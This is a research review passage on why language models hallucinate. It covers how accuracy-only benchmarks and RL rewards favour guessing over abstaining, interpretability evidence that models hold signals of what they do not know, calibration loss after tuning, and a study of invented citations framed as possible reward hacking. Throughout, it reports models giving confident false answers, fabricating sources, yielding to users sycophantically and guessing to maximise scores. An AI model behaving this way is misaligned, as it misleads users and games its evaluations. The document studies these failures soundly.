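In its survey of earlier work, the research paper *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback on hallucination as still debated. The evidence that tuning helps includes studies, cited in OpenAI's paper, in which several kinds of preference tuning reduced false statements such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

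The formula for the tuned model suggests why both findings could be right. Most raters know that breaking a mirror doesn't bring seven years of bad luck, so they can mark down an answer that says it does, and tuning will make that answer rarer. Without sources to check, they can't do this for a plausible but wrong date of birth or an invented book title. Preference tuning is therefore likely to work well against popular errors and badly against obscure ones.

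Replacing the raters with a reward model adds another problem, because the reward model has gaps in its own knowledge. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were true. If all the unfamiliar answers in the training data were true, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, including false ones, and if they were all false, it gave unfamiliar answers low scores. A language model trained with the first kind of reward model will be rewarded for inventing things that the reward model can't check. Kang and colleagues found that reward models that avoid scoring unfamiliar claims too highly led to more factual biographies and plot summaries. Preference tuning can therefore make a model more or less factual, depending on which claims the raters or reward model can recognise and how they score the rest. These results don't show whether chatbots make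 things up more often than their base models, which would require direct comparisons.

### Why accuracy scoring favours a guess

The argument about scoring doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Under accuracy scoring, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, then

expected score for answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

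expected score for abstaining = 0

Answering is better whenever p is above zero. A model that knows nothing about a stranger's birthday would still gain 1/365 of a point on average by naming a date. Kalai and colleagues add that some answer must have a probability above zero of being correct, because there are finitely many possible answers and the test counts at least one of them as correct. They also point out that the result holds for a model with a search engine, which does best by guessing whenever its search finds nothing.

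To see how common this kind of scoring is, the researchers looked at ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards, as they stood in June 2025. Nine of them marked answers simply right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining:

- GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, which are multiple-choice tests
- BIG-Bench Hard, which mixes multiple choice with exact answers
- Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH, two sets of maths problems
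- IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions
- SWE-bench, in which a model has to fix faults in real software
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields

The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, and "I don't know" would probably get the same. A "fair" reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so even WildBench may score a made-up answer above "I don't know".

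The nine-out-of-ten figure comes from a small survey, and abstention is hardly relevant to some of these tests. IFEval, for example, asks for things like a summary of more than 300 words without commas, and nobody expects a model to reply that it doesn't know. The survey also describes a single point in time, and one of the leaderboards it covers, the Open LLM Leaderboard, stopped updating in 2025. Still, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) lists four older, widely used tests with the same fault. On two of them, MMLU and HellaSwag, a model that picks at random among the four options will score 25 per cent, while one that always abstains will score zero.

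### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the harm in teaching models to guess with two of OpenAI's models. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

Ranking the models by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When GPT-5-mini did answer, it was right 43 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for o4-mini. Compared with GPT-5-mini, o4-mini's share of right answers was 4.6 percentage points higher and its share of wrong answers was 56 points higher, which is about twelve extra wrong answers for each extra right one.

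GPT-5-mini scored lower than o4-mini in the original comparison because it abstained, not because it knew less. The researchers checked this by telling both models, in one sentence, that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini then answered nearly everything and got 21.8 per cent right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2 per cent, while its wrong answers rose to 76.7 per cent.

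Developers face the same trade-off when they try to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four leading models from late 2025 or earlier. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers in all four models. It also lowered their accuracy, from 71 to 61 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49 to 36 per cent for Grok 4, so a company that judged the safeguard by accuracy alone would reject it.

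### Leaderboards select models, but do they train them?

An obvious objection is that a leaderboard ranks models that already exist, and publishing a score doesn't change their parameters. The proof shows what behavior would earn a model the highest score, but a model can't learn from a score that isn't used to train it.

Kalai and colleagues reply that developers effectively optimise for these scores when they choose a model's data, architecture and training algorithms. If a team tries ten training recipes and keeps the one with the highest accuracy, it will tend to keep one that produces guessing, even if no training run rewarded a guess. This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how strong the effect is, and outsiders can't easily do so.

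Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can encourage guessing more directly, because the scores are the training signal. Ravikumar distinguishes this from selection by leaderboard and notes that some benchmarks are used for both. For example, researchers both test and train models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In training, an honest "I can't solve this" scores no higher than a wrong answer.

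Kang and colleagues' experiments show that rewards like these can produce guessing. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 2 7B on trivia and multiple-choice questions, with 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or an abstention. These rewards favour the same behaviour as accuracy scoring, which also treats wrong answers and abstentions alike. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed. The researchers then raised the reward for abstaining to 0 and kept the other two the same. Answering now had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the answer had more than a 60 per cent chance of being right, and the model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions. Because the two training runs differed only in how they rewarded abstention, they are the clearest evidence that scoring can cause guessing when used in training.

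It is harder to tell how much this matters in commercial models. Ravikumar cites a study in which training on GSM8K made models more likely to call software tools that weren't available, although the maths problems involved no tools. He also cites *AbstentionBench*, which found that training models to reason made them, on average, 24 per cent worse at abstaining. That average comes from only two pairs of models, and the models in each pair may have differed in more than their rewards.

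GPT-5-mini is evidence that developers can resist this pressure. OpenAI released it when leaderboards still mainly measured accuracy, yet it declined to answer nearly two-thirds of the questions in SimpleQA. OpenAI's published guidelines rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. A developer that follows this ranking can evidently train a model to abstain much more often, but the model will place lower on leaderboards that count only correct answers.

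## Whether models carry a usable signal of what they do not know

GPT-5-mini abstained on some SimpleQA questions and got 43 per cent of the others right. When Kalai and colleagues told it to guess instead of abstaining, it got only about 9 per cent of the additional questions right, assuming its accuracy on the others stayed about the same. So something in the model had separated the questions it could probably answer from the ones it probably couldn't.

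Without a signal of what a model does not know, training could change how often the model abstains but not which questions it abstains on. Suppose a model can answer 40 out of 100 questions correctly. If it abstains on 50 at random, it loses about 20 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and its remaining answers are no more reliable than before. If it can tell which questions it would get wrong, it can abstain on 50 of those and keep all 40 right answers.

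Ackermann and Emanuilov claim that nothing inside a transformer separates what it has learned from what it hasn't. If so, a model can only abstain at random. If a signal does exist and the model answers anyway, the problem is how training has connected the signal to the output. People who blame tuning and scoring would expect that. It also fits the statistical view, because a base model imitates writers who seldom say "I don't know", regardless of what the network has stored.

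In the best-known early study, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked language models to evaluate their own answers. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026), larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could assess what they had written. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) describes the self-assessment as only partially calibrated. Later researchers have looked for the signal inside the network, often before the model has written anything.

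### The margin between answering and abstaining

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The models were tested on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, half of them unanswerable. In KUQ, the unanswerable questions are about things nobody knows, such as future events. In SQuAD 2.0, they come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer. In MuSiQue, they require several documents, one of which is missing.

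The researchers looked at each model just before it wrote its first token. At that point it has computed a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which it then converts into a probability. They listed 17 tokens that typically open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Cannot" and "I", and defined a margin:

Δ = highest logit among all other tokens − highest logit among the 17 abstaining tokens

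A positive margin (Δ) favours answering. In one example Δ was 3.25, which made the leading answering token e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable as the leading abstaining token. The sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6 per cent of cases. Most of the exceptions were responses that began like an answer but ended in abstention.

Nguyen and colleagues used a standard score, AUROC, to measure how well the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.81, and scores ranged from 0.64 for Llama 3.2 3B on SQuAD to 0.91 for Qwen 3.5 9B on MuSiQue. Yet the margin favoured answering on 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions.

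Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge. But the models made the opposite mistake about as often, since the margin favoured abstaining on roughly three in ten answerable questions. Qwen 3.5 9B had the best record on unanswerable questions, favouring an answer on only 11 per cent of them, but it also favoured abstaining on 45 per cent of the answerable ones. Some of these errors come from the signal itself being imperfect, regardless of how the model uses it.

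### An early push and a late correction

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, which transforms the information at each position. Each head and MLP adds its output to a running total, and the model computes its logits from the final total. The margin is therefore roughly a sum of contributions, some pushing towards an answer and others towards abstention.

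Nguyen and colleagues gave each component on a shortlist a dial running from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). They trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training with added pressure to turn every dial up and, separately, to turn every dial down. They called components commitment-promoting if they stayed on despite the downward pressure, and abstention-promoting if they stayed off despite the upward pressure. The two groups form what they call the commit-abstain circuit, typically about 5 per cent of a model's components.

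For about the first 80 per cent of the layers, the margin in favour of answering grew whether or not the model ended up answering. When the model correctly abstained, the margin then dropped sharply below zero. When it wrongly answered, the margin kept rising until about 90 per cent of the way through the layers, then fell but stayed above zero.

As expected, removing the abstention components made the models answer more, with 17.1 per cent of decisions flipping from abstaining to answering and 7.8 per cent flipping the other way. Removing the commitment components also made them answer more, although it should have made them abstain more. In that case, 31.7 per cent of decisions flipped to answering and 3.4 per cent to abstaining. Removing these components also cut the AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for removing the same number of random components. The components that push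 towards an answer therefore also seem to carry much of the information about whether the question has an answer.

The researchers also amplified each group by up to three times. They then trained a small separate network to predict from the circuit's contributions whether the model should answer. The last figure in the table is derived from that network's overall accuracy of 81.4 per cent on an evenly split test.

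| Change | Declined, though answerable | Answered, though unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Commitment components amplified | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention components amplified | 41.5% | 19.7% |
| Small network decides | 12.7% | About 25% |

Moderate amplification mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other, much as moving a threshold would. Amplifying the commitment components to ten times their normal strength or more almost eliminated abstention on answerable questions, but amplifying the abstention components even a thousand times did not eliminate false answers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the correction is too weak as well as too late.

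The component labels need some care because they depend on a comparison between answerable and unanswerable questions. In one worked example, a component is labelled abstention-promoting even though it pushes towards answering on both, by 0.3 on answerable questions and by 1.5 on unanswerable ones. The rise and fall of the running total is better evidence for an early push and a late correction than the number of components with each label.

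The small network provides the strongest evidence that the models contained information they weren't using. It reduced both kinds of error, while a network of the same size that read random components outside the circuit barely outperformed the model's own margin. The small network also improved decisions by an average of 6.9 percentage points on two benchmarks it hadn't trained on. Most of the benefit, though, came from answering more of the answerable questions, and false answers fell by only about five points.

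All ten models had been through post-training, so the study can't show whether tuning built the circuit. It also left out wrong answers to answerable questions. For example, a stranger's birthday has an answer that the model may not have stored, which is a different problem from a question about the future. The wording of some unanswerable questions may also reveal that they are unanswerable.

### A refusal that familiar names switch off

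In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to questions about people. They broke the model's internal activity into features, patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name. They traced which features strengthened or suppressed others. When they gave the model the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with pickleball. When they put the question in a chat format, it produced an apology and a statement that it had no definite record of such a sports figure.

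In the chat format, features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activated a group of "can't answer" features by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened this activation. A question about Michael Jordan activated a group the researchers labelled "known answer", which suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball".

To test this account, the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, and the model named a sport seemingly at random, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But the interventions had to be very strong, and activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, so the researchers had probably found only part of the mechanism.

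The default refusal almost certainly comes from post-training, because the chat format triggers it and the same network invented a sport when that format was absent. The ability to recognise a name could have developed before post-training.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) provides good evidence that models carry a usable signal of what they do not know. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent a model's internal state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. The autoencoders learned their features from the base version of Gemma 2. The researchers asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

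In all four categories, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One feature responded to "12 Angry Men" and another to "20 Angry Men". The same pair distinguished the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from the non-existent "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues then used these base-model features to steer the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent an answer about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

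The unknown-name feature also weakened the attention heads that normally retrieve facts about a name, so it does more than trigger an apology. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed a mechanism the base model already had. Zucchet and colleagues' small transformer had no post-training, and it was also less confident about people it hadn't seen.

A model can have the signal and still report it inaccurately. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat model whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it leaned towards "Yes".

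### H-Neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for signs of hallucination in individual neurons, the small units that make up a network's MLP blocks. They asked six tuned models each trivia question ten times. They collected 1,000 cases in which a model answered correctly every time and 1,000 in which it answered incorrectly every time. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart using as few neurons as possible, and it needed fewer than one in a thousand.

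On new trivia answers, the classifier was right 70 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for a classifier using the same number of random neurons. The researchers also asked the models about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". The classifier detected invented answers well in most models, but for Llama 3.1 8B it was right only 43 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

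When Gao and colleagues amplified these neurons, the models became more likely to accept false premises (such as the idea that cats have feathers), to give up correct answers when a user objected, and to follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues call this over-compliance. Under this interpretation, the neurons push the model to give people what they ask for more than they record what it hasn't learned.

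To find out where the neurons came from, Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers to the six corresponding base models, and they predicted errors better than chance in all of them. In most models, tuning had also changed these neurons' weights less than those of other neurons. This is good evidence that the pattern exists before tuning, but weaker evidence that tuning plays no part in hallucination, because tuning could leave a neuron alone and change how the rest of the network responds to it. Gao and colleagues also read the neurons while the model was writing its answer, which is late for deciding whether to answer at all.

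*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on two Gemma models with 4 billion parameters each. Detection worked again, with Gemma 3 reaching an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia and 0.97 on biomedical questions, but only 0.63 on questions people had typed into a search engine. However, 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma 3 were closely correlated with neurons the method had not selected, so they were not unique.

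Switching off nine of these neurons lowered Gemma 3's accuracy on trivia only slightly, from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent. The drop is also odd, because silencing neurons that cause hallucination shouldn't make a model less accurate. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, so accuracy may have fallen because the model refused more often.

### Familiarity is not truth

The Anthropic researchers also found a case where recognizing a name led to a wrong answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they kept the model from declining. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model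 declined to answer. It had declined without any intervention when asked the same question about a less famous researcher.

This supports a sceptical reading of all these signals, that a model may recognise a subject without having any indication of whether its answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, using 12,293 factual prompts on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They blocked the model's attention to the name in each prompt and measured how much its prediction changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and unassociated otherwise.

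An example of an associated hallucination is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The model has learned a strong connection between Obama and Chicago. The connection is real, but Chicago is the wrong answer to a question about his birthplace. For a little-known name such as Brenda Johnston, the model has no such connection and produces a plausible city.

| Type of answer from Llama 3 8B | Number | AUROC for telling it from a correct answer | Refused after training to refuse this type |
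|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | – | – |
| Associated hallucination | 1,406 | 0.48–0.69 | 33% |
| Unassociated hallucination | 7,381 | 0.86–0.93 | 82% |

Cheang and colleagues trained a model to refuse one type of hallucination while still giving its correct answers. It learned this fairly well when the errors came from weak associations and badly when they came from strong ones. Training can apparently teach a model to refuse questions it would get wrong, but only where the model carries a signal that it does not know the answer.

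About 84 per cent of Llama's wrong answers on these prompts were unassociated, so the sceptics' objection applies to a minority of its errors. However, users tend to ask about better-known subjects. For the most popular group of subjects, judged by Wikipedia page views, 14 per cent of all responses were associated hallucinations and 34 per cent were unassociated. For the least popular group, the figures were 1 and 94 per cent. A model that abstained on unfamiliar names would avoid most wrong birthdays for obscure people, but it would still make confident mistakes about famous people.

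### Probes on new kinds of question

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal state, for example to predict whether an answer is right. If models had one general signal of truth, a probe trained on one kind of question should work on other kinds too.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) applied the H-Neurons method to five models and six kinds of task: trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. Classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.78 on the kind of task they were trained on and 0.56 on the others, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. But the finance task was to label the sentiment of sentences and the code task was to spot security flaws, so a wrong answer on either is an error of judgement rather than an invented fact. Gao and colleagues had more success with classifiers trained on trivia, which were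 right 66 to 76 per cent of the time on biomedical questions. The signal seems to carry over better between subjects than between types of task.

Armstrong and colleagues found a similar limit by a simpler method. They gave small models questions with right and wrong answers, and averaged the difference between the models' internal states over 50 questions. This average gives a direction for scoring new answers. A direction from school science questions helped pick the right answers in other exam subjects, but not on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. In two of the three models they compared, the directions for different tests were nearly at right angles, meaning they had almost nothing in common.

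With 50 examples from TruthfulQA, the method picked the true answer 72 to 81 per cent of the time, compared with 29 to 40 per cent using the model's own probabilities. So models may carry some internal signal that a claim is false, even when it is a popular misconception. But the method may also have learned the style of TruthfulQA's true answers, which are often more cautious than the false ones.

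### Recognising hard questions

A probe can also look better than it is if it detects that a question's topic is obscure, because it will then predict many errors without detecting anything about the answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a probe with predictors that use only the prompt, including the difficulty of its category. The internal state improved predictions of correctness by only 2.4 percentage points, and made them 2.5 points worse among questions about obscure subjects. The paper points out that the model itself determines whether it refuses, so its internal state must contain that decision, but whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, so the internal state needn't contain that information.

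Other recent comparisons also find modest gains. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding internal states to information from the output raised the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.06. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten features of the visible answer matched or outperformed probes when models wrote answers normally. It did find hidden information in an artificial task, where the model judged statements about where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. For short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. For paths too long for the model to follow, it found almost no hidden information.

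These results undermine the claim that models have hidden knowledge of the truth, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that models can learn when to abstain. A model can use the obscurity of a name as a signal, just as a researcher can, and a model that abstains on obscure names will avoid many false answers. It will also decline some questions it could have answered, because it can't easily identify which obscure facts it has stored. Gekhman and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a model to say "I don't know".

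There is some evidence that models carry a signal that reflects more than question difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run the same layers repeatedly, and examines their internal states early in their written reasoning, before they state an answer. After accounting for difficulty, those states added little to predictions of success across different questions. But they could still be used to distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same question, which difficulty can't explain. This could help a reasoning model detect errors in its working. It would be less useful for a question about a stranger's birthday, where there may be no successful attempt to compare.

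## Whether tuned models make things up more often than the base models they come from

Ferrando and colleagues found features for unfamiliar names in a base model. If tuning is the main reason that chatbots answer despite such features, they should make things up more often than their base models. Most researchers have tested a related but different claim, that tuning makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right. The evidence for that claim is good, but people often cite it as if it proved that tuned models make things up more often.

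### Calibration before and after tuning

The best-known evidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave GPT-4 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and compared the probability the model assigned to each option with how often that option was correct. The two matched closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards.

Later releases rarely include such a check. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Most of what outsiders know about the calibration of newer models therefore comes from tests on models with downloadable weights.

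Calibration is easy to measure on multiple-choice tests because each answer is a single letter. It is harder to measure when a model writes freely, because different strings, such as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", can mean the same thing. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore put each question to a model 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers amount to "Paris", the model is 70 per cent confident. The researchers then compared this confidence with how often the most common answer was right.

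They ran more than 650 of these evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, the hard factual questions in SimpleQA and two sets of maths problems. Base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated, including the smallest. Tuned models were often overconfident. So a base model that hasn't learned someone's birthday should give different dates when asked repeatedly, while an overconfident model keeps giving the same wrong date. Kalai and colleagues' safeguard of asking twice and abstaining if the answers differ should therefore catch fewer errors in an overconfident model.

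Nakkiran and colleagues explain the base models' calibration much as Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining keeps δ small. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the same kind of loss as pretraining, so they had no reason to expect it to harm calibration as much as preference tuning. They tested three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference tuning without a reward model.

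An earlier study, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), instead found that instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, significantly damaged calibration, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback then did little further harm. Badly balanced machine-written examples made the damage worse, so the two studies may disagree because their training examples differed.

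In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six base models with their tuned versions on MMLU. They measured calibration error by sorting the models' probabilities into ten bands, such as 60 to 70 per cent, and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, with more weight on bands that contained more answers. A model that was always 90 per cent confident and right 70 per cent of the time would have an error of 0.20.

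| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

When the tuned models in the table answered in the usual chat format, their calibration error was on average 0.16 higher than that of the base models. When the researchers prompted them like base models instead, the error was still 0.13 higher. Most of the increase therefore comes from the tuning itself.

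The chat format does introduce a bias. The researchers showed tuned models a question with an answer and asked how confident they were that the answer was right. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer appeared as their own earlier message than when it came from the user, depending on how the researchers asked. When the researchers attributed each of a question's four options to the model in turn, its confidence added up to between 198 and 315 per cent, when it should have added up to 100. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias to a smaller degree. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure of what it just said is therefore a poor way to check the answer.

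Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether rewarding a model for sycophancy, or agreeing with users even when they are wrong, would damage its calibration. Qwen3 8B earned 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and lost 1 for contradicting it, with a bonus for confident language. After 750 training steps, its calibration error on 1,000 MMLU questions went from 0.097 to 0.103. The error was 0.099 in a copy fine-tuned on correct trivia answers instead.

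A difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.38), so the experiment did not produce the collapse named in the paper's title. The experiment also isn't a true comparison with a base model, because the model had already corrected the planted error in two of three trial prompts before the sycophancy training, which Sahoo attributes to earlier instruction tuning. Longer or stronger sycophancy training might still have a clear effect.

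### Overconfidence without more wrong answers

In all six of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' pairs, the tuned model gave fewer wrong answers than the base model, even though its confidence had become less reliable. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exam questions also rose slightly after post-training, from 73.7 to 74.0 per cent, and its score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, improved a lot.

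Overconfidence can reduce the number of wrong answers. Suppose a model faces 100 questions with two possible answers each, and the answer it prefers is right 60 times. If it is calibrated, it gives its preferred answer a probability of 60 per cent. When it samples its answers from these probabilities, it gets about 52 questions right, because 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If tuning raises the probability of the preferred answer to 95 per cent, the model becomes badly overconfident but gets about 59 right, seven more than before.

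The loss of calibration from preference tuning can also be easy to reverse. Kadavath and colleagues, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), found that a preference-tuned model looked very badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tasks. At that temperature, a split of 97 to 3 between two answers becomes about 80 to 20, which lowers the model's confidence without changing its preferred answer. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) uses further fine-tuning for the same purpose.

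A model can be badly calibrated and still almost always right. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this when base models reasoned step by step through school maths problems. A model's most common answer to a problem was nearly always correct, but it often appeared in only a modest share of the 50 attempts, so the model was underconfident.

Overconfidence still matters, because if a model is 95 per cent confident about nearly everything, its confidence is no guide to when it should abstain. The calibration studies therefore show that tuning makes errors harder to spot. Finding out whether tuning also makes errors more common requires counting them.

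### Invented citations at each stage of training

Naboulsi (2026) tested this for invented sources in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. If raters or reward models favour answers with sources, whether or not the sources exist, training could teach a model to invent them. Naboulsi preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model.

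The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third are about well-known works, and a third are about real but obscure ones, most of them cited between 2 and 49 times. The rest have no correct source, so any source a model gives for them must be wrong. Naboulsi checked this by searching databases for similar titles.

The three model families were Tülu 3 8B and Tülu 3 70B, both built on Llama 3.1, and OLMo 2 13B. Each family included checkpoints from four points in training: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after DPO, and the finished release. In the two Tülu families, the last step was reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

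Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts:

- the question alone
- the question with a request for at least two academic citations
- the question with a note that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation
- the question with a request for a long answer, without any mention of sources

This produced 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations. An answer counted as fabricated if it cited at least one invented source, so an answer without any sources counted as free of fabrication.

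On the obscure questions, the estimated fabrication rate was 4.8 per cent for the base models and 56.7 per cent for the tuned models. Across all types of question, asking for citations lowered the base models' rate from 9.0 to 0.8 per cent but raised the tuned models' rate from 34.2 to 73.7 per cent. Asking for a long answer raised the tuned models' rate only to about 45 per cent, so longer answers alone don't explain the increase when citations were requested.

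About four-fifths of the rise in the odds of a fabricated answer, measured on a logarithmic scale, came before preference tuning. The odds were 10 times those of the base model after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times after DPO, and they stayed at that level in the finished models.

This result fits poorly with the idea that raters teach models to fabricate, which DeVilling defends in *The Polite Liar*, because nobody compares answers at that stage. It fits better with Schulman's worry about example answers, since some examples may cite papers that the model never learned about.

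### Why the base models invented so few

The base models' low rate is not good evidence that they are more honest, because they cited sources much less often. OLMo 2's base model cited something in only 5 per cent of its answers, compared with 76 per cent for the finished model. The two Llama base models did so in about 20 per cent of answers, and the finished Tülu models in more than 80 per cent. When the prompt asked for citations, the original base models mostly stopped giving any. They may not have treated the request as an instruction, since a base model continues text rather than following instructions.

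This matters because the study calculates its fabrication rate over all answers, including those without citations. Suppose two models each invent half of their citations and never give more than one per answer. If one cites in 15 per cent of its answers and the other in 80 per cent, their fabrication rates will be 7.5 and 40 per cent. The second model gives its users far more false sources, but its citations are no less reliable than the first's.

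Base models make things up when they do answer, as Guo and Tan's did on most of their Wikipedia questions. In the citation study, tuning seems to have added a tendency to supply sources when asked.

Naboulsi later added three checkpoints to the study, and the results support this reading. One was the base version of Qwen2.5 72B, whose fabrication rate rose from 48 to 72 per cent when the prompt asked for citations, much as a tuned model's would. Naboulsi doesn't know why, but Qwen's pretraining data may already have contained chatbot-style text, as Olmo 3's did. Adding the three checkpoints made the rise on obscure questions smaller (from 8.1 to 44.8 per cent across all fifteen) but hardly changed the effect of asking tuned models for citations.

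### Reward hacking or obedience

Naboulsi designed the three types of question to test whether models invent sources because they lack knowledge or because they have an incentive to invent. A model that invents sources only because it can't recall any should behave similarly on obscure and unanswerable questions, since it has no source to give for either. If training had rewarded invention, Naboulsi expected the rate of invention to rise most steeply on the obscure questions, where the incentive is strongest.

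With twelve checkpoints, the extra rise on obscure questions was small and could have been chance, though the study had only a 73 per cent probability of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen checkpoints, that probability rose to 83 per cent, and the estimated effect was slightly negative.

Instruction-following alone could explain the main results. Tuned models do what users ask. If a model follows a request for two citations but has learned none, it will invent them, even if training never rewarded invention. Naboulsi accepts this and concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven. To settle the question, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether the fabrication rate changed.

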